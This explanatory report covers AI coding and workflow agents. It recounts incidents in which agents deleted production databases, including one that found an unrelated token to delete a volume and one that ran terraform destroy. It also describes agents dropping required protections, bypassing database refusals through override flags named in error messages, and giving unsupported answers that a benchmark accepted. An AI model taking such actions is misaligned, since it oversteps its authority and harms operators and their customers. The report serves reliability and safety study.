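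The evidence can also go out of date. In scripted tests without a language model, the first version of ARGUS allowed all 112 operations that relied on authority that had since expired, changed or become impossible to confirm. A version that rechecked the authority at the moment of action rejected all 112.

ARGUS protects only the tools that run through it, and only against losses that somebody has written a rule for. In the invoice job, an engineer would have to write a rule that no entry may go into the ledger unless a lookup has shown that its number is new. This is easier than writing an instruction for every possible fault, because she would not have to predict that the lookup might time out or what the agent might try instead.

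### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened to the company's database on April 24, 2026 in a post the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

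The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a storage disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed an API token, which works like a password for programs, and after searching found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volume deletion. The agent sent a single deletion request, and Railway's API carried it out without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database, along with the backups that customers could see.

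A fixed deployment script with the wrong credential would have received an authentication error and stopped. It would not have searched other files for a token, because nobody would have programmed it to. The staging environment would have stayed broken until someone corrected the credential, and the rental companies would not have noticed.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the model replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This is plausible, but the model wrote it after the deletion, so it isn't a record of what led to the command. The model also quoted one of the agent's rules, which forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The rule's purpose plainly covers deleting a volume, but its wording covers only git commands, and the agent deleted the volume with a different tool.

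Crane wrote his post before anyone had recovered the data. His company was working from a three-month-old backup, and he had spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. The next day he reported that Railway had restored everything. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quotes him as saying the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive learned of the problem. The ABC News report mistakenly describes Cursor as Railway's product. ABC asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but the report includes no reply from either.

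In Railway's blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that users have 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the dashboard, but the older API endpoint the agent called deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. The data survived because Railway kept separate disaster backups elsewhere.

### A course platform, February 2026

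Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata, he describes using Claude Code on February 26, 2026 to move another website to Amazon's cloud. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer.

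Without the file, Terraform started creating infrastructure that already existed. Grigorev noticed, stopped it, and told the agent to find the new duplicates and delete only those. The agent began removing them with Amazon's command-line tool. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so the agent could compare the two sets. He did not notice that the agent had unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.

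Then the agent had trouble with the deletions. "I cannot do it," it wrote. "I will do a terraform destroy." It added that this would be cleaner, since Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev read this, found it logical and let the agent continue. But Terraform's destroy command deletes whatever the state file lists, and the file now listed the course platform. The command deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups.

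While the agent deleted resources one at a time from a list of duplicates, anything not on the list was safe. When it changed methods, its goal was still to remove the duplicates, but the list no longer limited what it deleted. A fixed script working through the list would have reported the items it could not remove and left them running. Grigorev would have paid for some idle duplicates until he dealt with them himself.

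Amazon found a copy of the database that Grigorev could not see and restored it after 24 hours. He calls the incident his own fault. The agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), he says that AI assistants still save a lot of time and that he hopes others will learn from his mistakes.

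### An outage at Amazon, December 2025

The third case rests on weaker evidence, because no first-hand account of the agent's run is public. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing anonymous employees, reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused an outage the previous December. As Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* summarises the account, Kiro was working autonomously, came across an issue, and chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The reports do not identify the issue. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the outage lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China.

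Deleting and recreating an environment is often a sensible repair on a test system, where nobody depends on it in the meantime, but on a live service it leaves users without the service until the new environment is ready. A conventional deployment tool would have done this only if an engineer had written it into the procedure.

Amazon disputes the interpretation. It blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the interruption was brief and affected one service in one of 39 regions. That service shows customers their cloud costs. Amazon maintains that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. By default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since required a second engineer to review access to live systems.

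### Whether excessive permissions were the real cause

The argument in Amazon's reply applies to all three incidents. If the engineer's role, the PocketOS token and Grigorev's Terraform setup had permitted fewer actions, none of the damage would have happened. On this view, the agent only exposed an existing access problem.

Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, goes further and calls such cases failures of the tools. He has an interest in this conclusion because he leads engineering on Prisma, a database tool that he promotes as safer for agents, but his example is good. Some database tools refuse to run a command that would destroy data, but their error message names the option that overrides the refusal, so an agent that uses error messages to get past obstacles will find it. Madden reports that one request to change a field led in this way to 87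 deleted tables, since the project's configuration pointed to the live database. GitHub Next recommends that systems explain why they reject a request. Ideally, that explanation would help an agent correct a mistake without showing it how to switch off a protection.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how far PocketOS could have restricted its token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. These tokens limit where their holder can act, but he doesn't say that they limit what the holder can do there. So a token created to change the live system's domains might still have been able to delete its database.

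Narrower access would have prevented or reduced the harm in each case, so the argument is correct, but it is incomplete because broad access is much less dangerous when fixed code uses it. A program written to change domain names would have used the PocketOS token only for that, whatever else the token allowed. The program's code limits what it does, so its permissions matter mainly when it has a bug or an intruder takes control. An agent's actions aren't written in advance, so its permissions become the main limit on what it can do. A company that gives an agent the same access as the script it replaces therefore takes on more risk.

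A person at the keyboard might not have prevented the damage either. Grigorev read the agent's proposal and accepted it, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests.

Ordinary permissions also can't express every condition. The agent in the upload example needs permission to upload reports to do its job. The upload is unsafe because the scan is missing, and a rule that only allows or forbids uploads can't take that into account. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, agents dropped protections using tools that their tasks required. Restricting what an agent can write to would have saved the PocketOS database, but it would not stop the invoice agent from entering a duplicate in a ledger it must have access to.

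### What incident reports leave out

These cases don't show how often recoveries go well, because nobody writes a post when an agent finds a renamed setting and finishes the import. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases of damage by agents without an attacker. It was published by Cyera, a security company that sells products for controlling AI agents. If all 188 were failed recoveries, and agents had recovered from ten thousand faults in the same period, about one recovery in 53 would have caused reported damage. With ten million faults, it would have been about one in 53,000. Nobody has published the number of recoveries, so we can't tell from the number of cases which rate is closer to the truth.

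Many cases of damage come from errors in ordinary work, not from recoveries. In July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 emptied a developer's live database. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a Russian-language news report, the agent had passed the live database to Prisma as a disposable one, and Prisma clears disposable databases before use. The same month, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model tried to set up a temporary directory and deleted the user's home directory by mistake. Neither account mentions an obstacle the agent was trying to get round, and a policy of stopping at the first fault would not have prevented these errors.

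Companies that run agents have better data, but what they publish is also selective. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of those where users approved actions manually, and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent had taken a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Because these sessions had already looked suspicious, the percentages do not apply to ordinary use. For an earlier test of auto mode, Anthropic could collect only 52 real examples of agents going beyond what a user wanted.

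Incident reports also miss some of the harm. If an agent uploads a report without scanning it and the report contains nothing confidential, there is no incident. If it skips a backup, nobody finds out until someone needs the backup. Ma and colleagues defined the required protection beforehand and checked for it separately, which is how they could identify the 39 completed tasks that had lost it. A company that records only whether each task finished would count all 39 as successes.

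## Finding the cause of a failure that does not repeat

Suppose the invoice agent entered net amounts in the ledger on Tuesday instead of the gross amounts it needed, and an accountant noticed on Friday. If the old import job had caused the error, an engineer would have reproduced it from Tuesday's saved response, found the faulty line, changed only that line, and confirmed that the fix worked.

With the agent, the first step may fail because the agent may pick gross sums when she reruns Tuesday's import. The last step is more misleading because it can seem to succeed. If she rewrites the instructions and the agent then picks gross sums, she can't tell whether the new wording made the difference, since it sometimes picked them before the change.

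### Bugs that vanish on retry

In the 1980s Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Tandem Computers, divided software bugs into two kinds. A Bohrbug produces the same failure every time. A Heisenbug tends to vanish when somebody looks for it. It depends on temporary conditions, such as the order in which two processes run, so the operation usually succeeds on a second try. Gray conjectured that most bugs left in well-tested software are Heisenbugs, because testing has already removed the ones that repeat. He counted 132 software faults in error logs from several dozen systems, and only one was a Bohrbug.

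Gray saw this as good news, because a system that detects a fault and retries will survive most such faults. The invoice agent's mistake also tends to vanish on a rerun, but retrying doesn't help much, because nothing detected the wrong sums on Tuesday and so nothing would have triggered a retry. The unclear instruction also remains, so the mistake can return on any later night.

Other agent failures do repeat. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran three multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task and exchange messages, on 200 web tasks at temperature 0. They collected 536 failures and reran the task from the start three times for each one. The same failure returned in 67.97% of attempts, and in all three attempts for 41.42% of the failures. A judge model counted failures as the same only if they had the same mechanism; a wrong answer alone was not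 enough. The researchers also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once.

### Recording a run

Engineers have long used record and replay to debug ordinary programs whose behaviour varies between runs. A recorder stores every value that could differ, and replay runs the program again with the stored values in place of live ones. With an agent, those values include the model's responses.

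SymTrace, the recorder that Luan and colleagues built, stores the full prompt of each model call along with the model's settings, the tool descriptions, the required response format and the response. For each tool call it stores the tool's name, the arguments and the result. It also keeps the order of these events and the task, starting state and configuration. A simplified record of Tuesday's import would look like this:

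| Step | Request | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To the model: instructions and Tuesday's date | Fetch tonight's invoices |
| 2 | To the supplier: fetch invoices | Forty invoices, each with a gross and a net sum |
| 3 | To the model: everything so far | Write forty net sums to the ledger |
| 4 | To the ledger: write forty entries | Success |
| 5 | To the model: everything so far | Final message: forty invoices entered |

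To replay the run, the engineer starts the agent program on her own machine. The program assembles the first prompt and tries to send it to the model. The recorder intercepts the request, finds the matching record and returns the stored response. The program then requests the invoices and receives the forty from Tuesday. The replay continues this way until the run ends.

agrepl, an open-source tool, does this with a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the network and intercepts all its traffic. Developers therefore don't have to alter the agent's code, and a colleague can download a recorded run and replay it elsewhere. Its documentation describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution". Its creator reports in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) that 250 replays across five workloads all matched their recordings, and that the median step took 98.3% less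 time. A perfect score is what one would expect when every outside reply comes from a file. It shows that the recorder works, but it doesn't make the agent itself any more consistent.

### Matching a request to its record

The recorder has to match each request to a stored result. SymTrace requires the request to have the same content and the same position in the run. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that computes a short code, or hash, from the whole model request and looks up the response stored under it. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses the name of the call and a count, so the third call to a tool receives that tool's third recorded result.

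If a recorder returns results only in a fixed order, a harmless change in an agent's behavior can cause errors. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives the example of an agent that starts reading an insurance policy before the related submission instead of after it, so each request receives the other's data. Matching results to requests by the call's arguments and the state of the simulated system fixes this.

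If the agent program inserts the current date into the first prompt, matching on the exact content makes Friday's replay of Tuesday's run fail at step 1. The recorder therefore also has to supply Tuesday's date and any other value the program reads from its environment.

When a request doesn't match the record, SymTrace stops at once and reports the difference. The recorder in *NovaFabric* (2026) does the same by default but has an optional permissive mode. Stopping is inconvenient, but if the recorder returned a response to a different prompt, the engineer would be studying a run that never happened. Chronicle's check is looser. It raises an error if the program makes more or fewer calls of some kind than the record contains, but it misses calls that only change order.

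### Replaying the whole run or only its beginning

When the engineer replays the whole run, she can pause at step 3, read the exact prompt, and see that it contained both sums but no instruction about which to use. She can also test changes to the ordinary code between the calls. But she can't test new instructions this way, because the model generated the stored response at step 3 from the old ones. A strict recorder will reject the new prompt, and a permissive one may return the stored net sums whatever she writes.

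To test the instructions, she replays the run through step 2, changes the prompt for step 3, and lets a live model continue. Everything before the change is the same as in Tuesday's run.

Luan and colleagues tried to reproduce their 536 failures by replaying each run up to the step where annotators had located the failure, then continuing live from there. The same failure returned in 80.78% of these attempts, compared with 67.97% of complete reruns. With replay, 52.43% of the failures returned in all three attempts.

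The figure is below 100% mainly because the faulty step ran live. In one case, three replays began identically but ended in three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the replayed one because it had received too many requests. The failure also often came early, so in 71% of cases SymTrace could reuse only two or three recorded steps. Its advantage over rerunning was 9.8 percentage points in those cases and 25.7 points when it could reuse nine or more steps. Replay therefore helps most with long runs, where a fresh start is least likely to lead back to the same situation.

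### Why a successful rerun does not prove a fix

Suppose the invoice agent picks the wrong sum in 30% of runs, and the engineer's new instructions have no effect at all. Her next test will still succeed 70% of the time. She would need nine correct runs in a row before luck became an unlikely explanation, since

$$0.7^9 \approx 0.04$$

Luan and colleagues compared several ways to repair their 536 failures. Methods that started the task again had up to three attempts, while methods that intervened at one step of the recorded run had only one:

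| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun without guidance | 3 | 6.90% |
| Rerun after the system reviews its failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Rerun with advice from a critic agent | 3 | 3.73% |
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Intervene at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

Advice about the failed answer worked no better than trying again, which suggests that the reruns succeeded mostly by chance. A rerun can also succeed without fixing the original fault. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the web pages they retrieved did not contain the data. With two of the three methods, they said the rate was unknown. In the unguided rerun, they answered 30%, which they said was based on general historical patterns. The benchmark accepted this answer,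 although the agents still had no data.

In the most successful method, fixed rules and a judge model checked each step for symptoms such as a violated constraint, an unresolved error or repeated actions without progress. When a step looked suspicious enough, SymTrace rebuilt the run up to that point, added advice about the symptom to the prompt, and let the agents continue. This repaired about a fifth of the failures. Intervening at random steps repaired only 3.73%, so luck can't explain most of the improvement. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of finding the right step from that of giving the right advice.

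A control group measures luck directly. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, asked 13 models to diagnose failed runs and propose one replacement action for one step. They restored the situation before step $t$, substituted the proposed action $a'$ for the agent's own action $a_t$, and let the same agent continue five times. Then they did the same with the original action, as a placebo. The score is

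$$\hat{\rho}(t, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

where $Y_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ completes the task and 0 if it fails. The 62 failures came from a simulated back office of an online shop, and Canale and Soulis kept only those from which the agent rarely recovered unaided.

Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. A good score means that the replacement action rescued the run. That action may not identify the original mistake, because a later action can sometimes make up for an earlier error.

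### Which step to blame

A transcript doesn't show whether an event caused the failure or merely accompanied it, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They argue that anyone who blames something in an agent's history should rerun the agent from the same state with only that thing changed.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that tests each decision by having the same model make it again. The tool keeps the recorded actions before the chosen step, draws a new response at that step, runs the agent to the end, and repeats this many times. Because the model's responses vary, the result is a distribution of outcomes with a confidence interval.

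Imagine that the engineer tests each of the model's three decisions on Tuesday in this way, 20 times each:

| Decision redone | Runs that end with gross sums |
|---|---|
| Step 1: fetch the invoices | 14 of 20 |
| Step 3: write net sums | 14 of 20 |
| Step 5: report success | 0 of 20 |

Step 1 seems to matter as much as step 3 only because a run restarted at step 1 also makes the choice at step 3 again. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a new decision still clearly changes the outcome. Here that is step 3, since the wrong sums are already in the ledger by step 5.

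This rule does not work when two mistakes cause a failure only in combination. Redoing either one can prevent the failure, so each seems fully responsible. In these cases Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps. In an artificial run where the failure required errors at two of three steps, the method assigned those two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the third almost nothing. Shah validated the tool only on artificial runs with known causes, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

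Testing every step also takes a lot of computation. The failed runs in ReplayRCA had 66 steps on average, so continuing five times from each step would take 330 partial runs to diagnose one failure. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, trained a small model to predict which steps are worth replaying. The five steps it selected per run included about 93% of the steps that had proved most influential in replay, even for kinds of run missing from its training data.

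### Turning a recorded failure into a test

Once the engineer has repaired a fault, the recording can help keep it from coming back. Chronicle lets her choose which calls to replay from the recording and which to run live with new code. Chawla and Koul tested it on six incidents, one of which involved an invoice in the wrong currency. The test for that incident replays the model's recorded request, including the wrong currency, and sends it to the current version of the tool. The test passes if the tool refuses the request.

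In all six incidents, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on both the repaired code and versions with harmless edits. A test that also used the tool's recorded result was useless because it returned the old mistake even after the code was fixed.

Chawla and Koul then put 192 small faults into the repaired tools, one at a time. The tests caught 51. Another 110 did not change how the tool handled the recorded request, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. The other 31 changed details that the tests deliberately ignore. None of the undetected faults let the recorded mistake through, but each recording tests only one input. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests themselves and used simulated models.

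These tests check the code around the model. The engineer could program the ledger tool to reject net sums, then run Tuesday's recorded request against it after every change. If the test passes, the tool still blocks that request, but the agent may keep making the same choice every other night. The engineer needs live runs to measure how often it does.

### State that the recording misses

A live continuation is a fair test only if it starts from the same situation as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked whether restored runs matched the original, using 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. They used a fixed sequence of actions and no language model, so only the environment could vary. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time.

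Five copies of each restored state always agreed with one another, even though not every restored run matched the original. An engineer who compared only the copies would have concluded that the restoration was exact. The saved state lacked the current position in the random number sequence. Once the researchers stored that too, every restored run matched the original.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found similar gaps in AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps. They reran the agents' recorded code from 71 failed runs in fresh copies of the environment. With the benchmark's declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals in printed text, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched.

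Most of this gap of 26 runs came from text about when login tokens would expire. Comparing only database changes and test results shrinks the gap to four runs. A reconstruction can therefore fail a strict comparison over a trivial detail, although a live agent might still react to that detail.

A reconstruction can pass even the strict comparison and later behave differently. In one run the agent had logged in to its apps 20 times. Both reconstructions passed all three checks, but one had issued 20 different login tokens and the other had issued the same token every time. Liu and Lu then logged out, which cancelled the latest token, and sent a request with the first token. The reconstruction with 20 tokens accepted the request and changed a playlist. The other refused it because its only token had been cancelled. An engineer who tested a new prompt in one and the old prompt in the other might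 attribute a difference caused by the tokens to the prompt.

### The outside world and private data

Replaying a recorded reply doesn't repeat the changes it reports. If the engineer replays Tuesday's import through step 4, the agent program receives the message that forty entries are in the ledger, but her test ledger is empty. If the agent then runs live and checks the ledger, it will find nothing and may write all the entries again. Luan and colleagues therefore require that the live steps don't depend on earlier changes, or that someone restores those changes first. Connecting the replay to the real ledger would also be unsafe, because the live steps could add entries to it. Chawla and Koul recommend an isolated test system for any tool that can do damage.

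The live part also requires the original model. If the provider has retired it, the engineer can still replay the recorded responses, but any new response will come from a different model.

Recordings are sensitive because they contain whatever the agent received. For the invoice import, this includes suppliers' names and bank details, and perhaps a password that a tool returned by mistake. Chronicle removes secrets before it stores anything, since its recordings go into the same repository as the code. However, a replay can't return data that the recorder removed. According to agrepl's *Why Local-First?*, agrepl keeps its recordings on the developer's machine because they are sensitive, although a developer who shares a run also shares its contents.

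### Whether the model's own explanation is evidence

Tuesday's recording shows that the model chose the net sum from a prompt containing both, but not why it did. The engineer could ask the model, as Crane did after an agent deleted PocketOS's database, and she would probably get a sensible answer.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt a model's explanations of its own decisions. A model generates an explanation the same way as any other text, without access to the process that produced its decision. The explanation can also change from one run to the next. Yet people often find these explanations persuasive even when the model's answer is wrong.

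There is also evidence that they contain real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease and asked for an answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted the answer for a patient who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

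$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions. If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, it provides a quarter of the possible improvement. The measured share ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, so a model's explanation of itself seems to include something that an outsider can't work out.

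However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Better models may not solve this. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear trend with size among proprietary models, although *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models explained themselves more faithfully. Mayne and colleagues also asked for a single decision, with the explanation given alongside it. An agent that has to explain one choice from a long run days later may do worse.

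The engineer can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. In one case, the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers' system renamed them "a" and "b". The researchers also tried three tools that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. None helped another model predict the effect of such edits better than the transcript alone did.

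Suppose the invoice agent's explanation for using net sums is that the ledger column is headed "Cost". To test this, the engineer can replay Tuesday's run up to that choice and draw thirty responses with the original heading and thirty with a neutral one. If net sums are equally common in both sets, the heading was not the reason.

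## Testing and certifying a component whose behaviour varies

The engineer has to decide whether she has tested the repaired invoice agent enough to let it write to the ledger again. One passed test showed how the old import job would handle a given response every time. The agent can handle the same response differently on each run, so one clean run is only one sample of what it might do.

### How many clean runs are enough

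Suppose the agent fails each run with probability $p$ and the runs are independent. It then completes $n$ test runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The engineer wants so many runs that an agent with an unacceptable failure rate would rarely get through all of them. If "rarely" means 5% of the time, she solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

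| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Requiring 299 runs without a failure is the same demand as in pass^k, with a much larger $k$. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 100 or higher would meet it at most 5% of the time, so meeting it is evidence, but not proof, that the failure rate is lower.

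The test can also reject good agents. An agent that fails in 1 of 200 runs, half the rate the tester wants to rule out, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. She could decide beforehand to allow one failure, but then she needs 473 runs for the same confidence. If she rewrites the instructions after a failure, she has a different agent, and the count starts again.

The acceptable failure rate depends on how often the agent runs. A nightly import runs 365 times a year. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, the chance of at least one bad night in a year is 97%. At 1 in 10,000 it is under 4%, but a tester needs about 30,000 clean runs to rule out a higher failure rate. If each run takes two minutes, the test takes 1,000 hours, or 20 hours with fifty copies running at once. A company could do this once, but it might hesitate to repeat it whenever somebody edits the instructions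 or the provider retires the model.

Testers can easily overcount the evidence. Each run produces forty ledger entries, but the agent usually uses the same field for all forty, so eight clean runs count as eight trials, not 320. The evidence is also weaker if the checking program misses errors. If it misses half of the wrong ledgers, 299 clean verdicts can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 50, but not 1 in 100.

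The formula also assumes that the agent fails as often in tests as it does in use. For ordinary software, meeting this assumption means choosing test inputs that resemble the real ones. With a language model, the assumption can also be wrong because the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

### One failure in a billion hours

Tolerable failure rates are far lower for software that lives depend on. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered systems such as aircraft and nuclear-reactor control, which traditionally have a target failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours.

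Control software typically runs in a loop, taking in new sensor readings ten or more times a second. If it receives $K$ inputs an hour and fails on each with probability $p$, the probability of at least one failure within $t$ hours is

$$P(t) = 1 - (1-p)^{Kt}$$

To keep this at one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, with ten inputs a second, $p$ must be about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$. The average time to a failure is then ten billion hours. Testers who want to see just one failure would have to wait this long on average:

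| Copies under test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure gives only a crude estimate, so a proper test would take longer still. Fault-tolerant systems are also so expensive that a test can rarely include more than ten copies.

Engineers can't avoid impractically long testing by fixing bugs and projecting the improvement forward. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of bug removal. Extending the trend, they calculated that the program would reach the target reliability once its developers had removed 23 bugs. The 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

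The one exception is a system that receives inputs infrequently but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for the same target falls to 1.3 years. The nightly import runs infrequently enough to qualify, but each run of the agent takes far longer than a tenth of a second. At two minutes a run, the expected testing time is about 1,600 years.

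These figures assume that $p$ stays constant. Butler and Finelli point out that if it changed during a mission, testers would have to measure it separately for each stage, which would take even more time. An agent's failure rate may well change over a run, because its prompt grows with every step. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly calls the reliability levels that can be shown scientifically "relatively modest".

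### What determinism does for untested inputs

Butler and Finelli's argument applies to ordinary deterministic programs. In their account, a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and any fault is there from the start. A faulty program fails at random times because inputs from its environment arrive in an order nobody controls, and only some of them expose the fault. A deterministic program can therefore still fail on inputs that nobody tested.

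Running the invoice agent on a deterministic server wouldn't reduce the number of trials much either. Each night's prompt is new, so testing the agent means drawing prompts at random and counting the failures. The engineer would still need 299 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. She just wouldn't need to test the same prompt more than once.

The old job's advantage is that she can generalise from a test by reading the code. If every positive sum passes through the same line, a test with an invoice for 1,000 is good evidence about an invoice for 1,200. If forty suppliers each use their own format and the job has one routine for each, forty well-chosen tests might cover its normal work.

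An agent's success on one invoice format is weak evidence that it will succeed on the next. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 for each of forty formats, a tester would need 299 clean runs per format, or 11,960 in total. She could instead test 299 invoices drawn from the usual mix, but a clean result would limit only the average failure rate across that mix. A supplier who sends one invoice in 500 has a 55% chance of not appearing in such a sample, and the agent might get that supplier's invoices wrong every time.

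### Certifying how developers built the software

Because nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours, aviation regulators also examine how developers built the software. The main standard is DO-178C, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept. Every piece of software receives a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The level determines how much evidence the developers must produce, but it isn't a measured failure rate.

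Invoice imports are not certified under DO-178C, but the old import job can illustrate three of the standard's main demands. The first is traceability, which means developers link each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. An auditor could trace "Record the gross amount" to one line of the import job, and trace that line back to the requirement.

Developers also measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code their tests exercise. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If no test reaches the branch that handles foreign currencies, the measurement shows the gap, and either a test is missing or the code does something no requirement calls for.

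Configuration control ties the approval to one identified version of the software. If the developers change anything, they have to work out what the change affects and repeat the relevant checks.

Neural networks, including language models, don't fit this scheme. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that a network's behaviour comes from its training data, and that engineers can't link a particular weight to a requirement. Coverage also loses its meaning, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can produce 100% coverage. By that measure, the invoice agent's model would be fully tested after its first invoice, even if it had never processed a foreign currency.

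An agent can meet the requirement for configuration control if the company runs an open-weight model on its own machine and keeps everything around it unchanged. A hosted model makes this harder, because the provider may change the software around the model even if the weights stay the same.

### A substitute for traceability

To fill the gap, EASA has developed learning assurance. Developers supply evidence about the training data, the training process and the model's performance on unseen data, instead of a link from requirement to code. They start by defining an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the component has to work. For a camera that helps pilots land, the domain might specify the weather, the brightness and the amount of blur from vibration. They then have to show that their data represent this domain and give quantified bounds on how well the model's performance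 carries over to new data.

Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, has taken a small neural network through a comparable process at the FAA. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. The company deliberately chose a level D function, whose failure has only minor effects, and the pilot makes the decision. It documented the network's design and operating conditions, the data and training procedure, and the test results. The FAA then approved a method for showing that this evidence met its rules. It did not relax its requirements even though the network was only one part of a larger program.

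According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA gives more weight to evidence about the finished model than to the process that produced it. It expects developers to set requirements for properties such as expected error, confidence in each output and sensitivity to small input changes, and to show that the deployed model meets them.

These properties suit a network that produces a number. If it recommends 35,900 feet instead of 36,000, the error is small and easy to measure. The invoice agent chooses between two fields, so it can't be wrong by a small amount. A seemingly trivial rewording of the instructions can also alter a whole run, so a measurement of sensitivity would depend heavily on which rewordings the tester tried.

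### Three properties that "adaptive" can mean

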